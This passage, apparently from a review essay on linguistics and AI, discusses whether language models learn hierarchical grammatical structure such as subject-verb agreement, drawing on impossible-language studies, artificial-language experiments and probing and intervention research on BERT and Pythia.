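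The example also shows a limit of the reply, which establishes only that a probabilistic learner can represent the rule. In this grammar, "agree with the first noun" makes the same predictions as "agree with the subject", so even perfect prediction would not show which rule a model had learned. English has sentences in which the two rules give different results, such as "Near the cabinets, the key is", but whether a model has learned the right rule from them is an empirical question, as Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge. They also concede that the parses recovered from models can be wrong and that models do not always generalise as people seem to.

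The kind of test also matters. Murphy and colleagues gave models a made-up meaning for "glart" and asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald object that many people would fail this test, though recent versions of ChatGPT and Claude answered it well. Explaining a grammatical judgement is also a different ability from choosing the right verb in ordinary text, and a model might use a different mechanism for it.

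### Languages that people do not learn

Bolhuis and colleagues base their case on more than strings. They argue that people can tell possible from impossible human languages and that models cannot. An impossible language in this sense has rules based on word order alone, such as "the third word is always a negative". Bolhuis and colleagues cite brain-imaging experiments in which a network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to such rules. They add that children cannot acquire these rules.

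In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) review experiments and conclude that models often learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. They attribute the difficulty models have with some impossible languages to those languages being more complex or simply random.

Futrell and Mahowald dispute the evidence. In a 2024 study they co-wrote, every impossible variant of English was harder for models to learn than English. They also point out that participants in one of the brain-imaging studies learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian.

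As evidence against models, Bolhuis and colleagues cite two studies in which models learned backwards English and normal English equally well. This finding bears less on hierarchy than it seems to, because reversing the words of a sentence keeps its phrases nested. For example, "the key to the cabinets is" becomes "is cabinets the to key the". The phrase about the cabinets is still inside the phrase headed by "key", and the verb still agrees with "key". A learner that looked for phrases inside phrases, with no preference for direction, would be expected to do equally well on both.

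A model that can learn a linear rule does not necessarily use one for English. The argument from impossible languages concerns a learner's biases, while the four tests concern what it has learned from training. In Petty and Frank's experiment, small transformers trained on ambiguous data adopted the nearest-noun rule, but Ahuja and colleagues found that training to predict every word favoured the hierarchical rule. A model could reach the same grammar as a child even if it started with a wider range of possible grammars and saw much more text.

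A model can therefore process language differently from people and still have symbolic structure. Lappin argues that models match or exceed people at agreement but process language differently, partly because they retain far more of the preceding text. Part of the evidence is that people's ratings of how natural a sentence sounds move towards the middle of the scale when they read a text first. In a 2026 study by Jang and colleagues, seeing an image first had almost no such effect on people, but it did affect the ratings of models that process both images and text. Lappin takes this to mean that people filter out information that models keep. If so, the difference is one of memory and attention, and a system with agreement rules could show either pattern.

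### Structures as units of statistics

When the critics contrast statistics with structure, they also assume that statistics are about words. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* that once a model has learned a structure, it begins to track the contexts in which the whole structure occurs.

They tested the idea on an artificial language of seven-token sequences. It had four word classes, A, B, M and N, with 20 words each, and 100 filler words that carried no information. Three neighbouring words could form the pattern BAA or ABA. M words accompanied BAA, and N words accompanied ABA. Both patterns contain two A words and one B word, so M and N words look the same if one only counts which words occur together. Extra sequences ensured that M and N appeared together exactly as often as expected by chance.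 Only the order of the A and B words distinguished the contexts of M from those of N.

Small BERT-style transformers learned the distinction. In one model, the vectors for A and B words had separated by training step 4,000, and those for M and N words by step 39,200. When the researchers replaced every BAA with ABA, so that nothing distinguished M from N, a model trained for 1.5 million steps never separated them. Another test hid the words on either side of a B–A pair. An M elsewhere in the sequence meant the missing A came after the pair, and an N meant it came before. Across 100 training runs for each of three model sizes, the models eventually gave almost all the probability to A words in the right position, including in combinations absent from training.

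The result shows that statistical learning can capture more than which words occur together. It is less clear whether the model learned the whole three-word pattern as a unit. Two A words are adjacent in BAA but not in ABA, so a model could distinguish the contexts from that pair alone. The experiment also tested only one level of structure, and Wang and colleagues leave recursion, in which learned structures combine into larger ones, to future work.

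It did not test agreement either, but the same idea applies. A model that treated "the key to the cabinets" as a unit of the same kind as "the key" could learn that such units precede "is", whatever nouns they contain. It would then have learned something close to a noun phrase with a number feature by tracking distributions. Elimination would correctly describe how the model learned, although the result could still be an implementation of symbolic structure.

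### Two tempting inferences

Many readers of probing studies conclude either that a model must be symbolic, because a linear probe can recover agreement features from it, or that it cannot be symbolic, because those features come from a vector it learned statistically.

Millière offers a distinction that helps with the first. Drawing on Shea's 2018 philosophical account of representation, he sets three conditions for a pattern in a model to represent a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, the model must use that information for the task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the feature. Smoke carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it, whereas a smoke alarm can, as when burnt toast sets it off.

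A successful probe addresses only the first condition. Showing that BERT chooses verbs less accurately after grammatical number is erased from it addresses the second. For the third, Millière points to experiments like that of Giulianelli and colleagues, in which shifting an LSTM's states towards the correct number repaired some of its errors, so in those cases the states had presumably been wrong.

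Whether a state is wrong, though, depends on what it is supposed to represent. In Pythia-70m, a plural main subject activates a plural-verb feature throughout the relative clause, which pushes the model towards a plural verb after "The lawyers that the minister", where the verb should be singular. If the feature means "the main subject is plural", it is correct, but a later step uses it at the wrong time. If it means "a plural verb comes next", the feature is wrong. The three conditions can therefore establish that a state represents number without establishing which word's number it represents.

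Showing that a model represents agreement features does not show that it has symbolic structure. A thermostat's sensor carries information about temperature, the thermostat uses that information, and the sensor can be wrong, yet a thermostat has no grammar. A program that copies the number of the nearest noun also meets these three conditions for representation. To show symbolic structure for agreement, a model must also pass the tests of binding and extension.

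One experiment that Millière describes comes closer to testing the role of subject. In 2021 Ravfogel and colleagues changed BERT's internal record of whether a word was inside a relative clause, without changing the word's number. BERT's verb choices shifted in the way English grammar would predict if the word's position in the sentence had really changed. Because the edit targeted structure, it bears on binding in a way that reversing "singular" and "plural" does not. The experiment shows that BERT uses clause boundaries when choosing a verb, but not how it picks out the subject within a clause.

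The second inference assumes that continuous numbers learned from data cannot realise discrete structure. The tensor product is a counterexample, since it binds words to roles using continuous numbers, which training can produce. Testing whether later layers respond the same way to weakly and strongly plural states could settle whether the model realises discrete structure, which the vector's format and its origin in training leave open.

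The final probabilities are poor evidence about whether a model's number feature is discrete. The formula that turns a hidden state into probabilities is smooth, so a model with a perfectly discrete number feature would still give "is" a probability such as 0.51, with the rest going to words like "was" and "in". So we should expect graded output under every position in the debate. Frequency effects are better evidence of graded processing, but we also need to know where in the model they arise, because a bias towards common words in the last layers would not affect a discrete number feature in earlier layers.

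Researchers who accept the evidence from interventions still disagree about how exact the structure has to be. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Millière argues that models implement specific algorithms and that researchers can rigorously test whether these match the ones linguists propose. Futrell and Mahowald expect less clear answers. They warn that a sufficiently flexible method of interpretation can find structure that is not there. They also point out that anyone who demands a circuit that computes a grammatical function exactly will not find one in a neural network or a brain.
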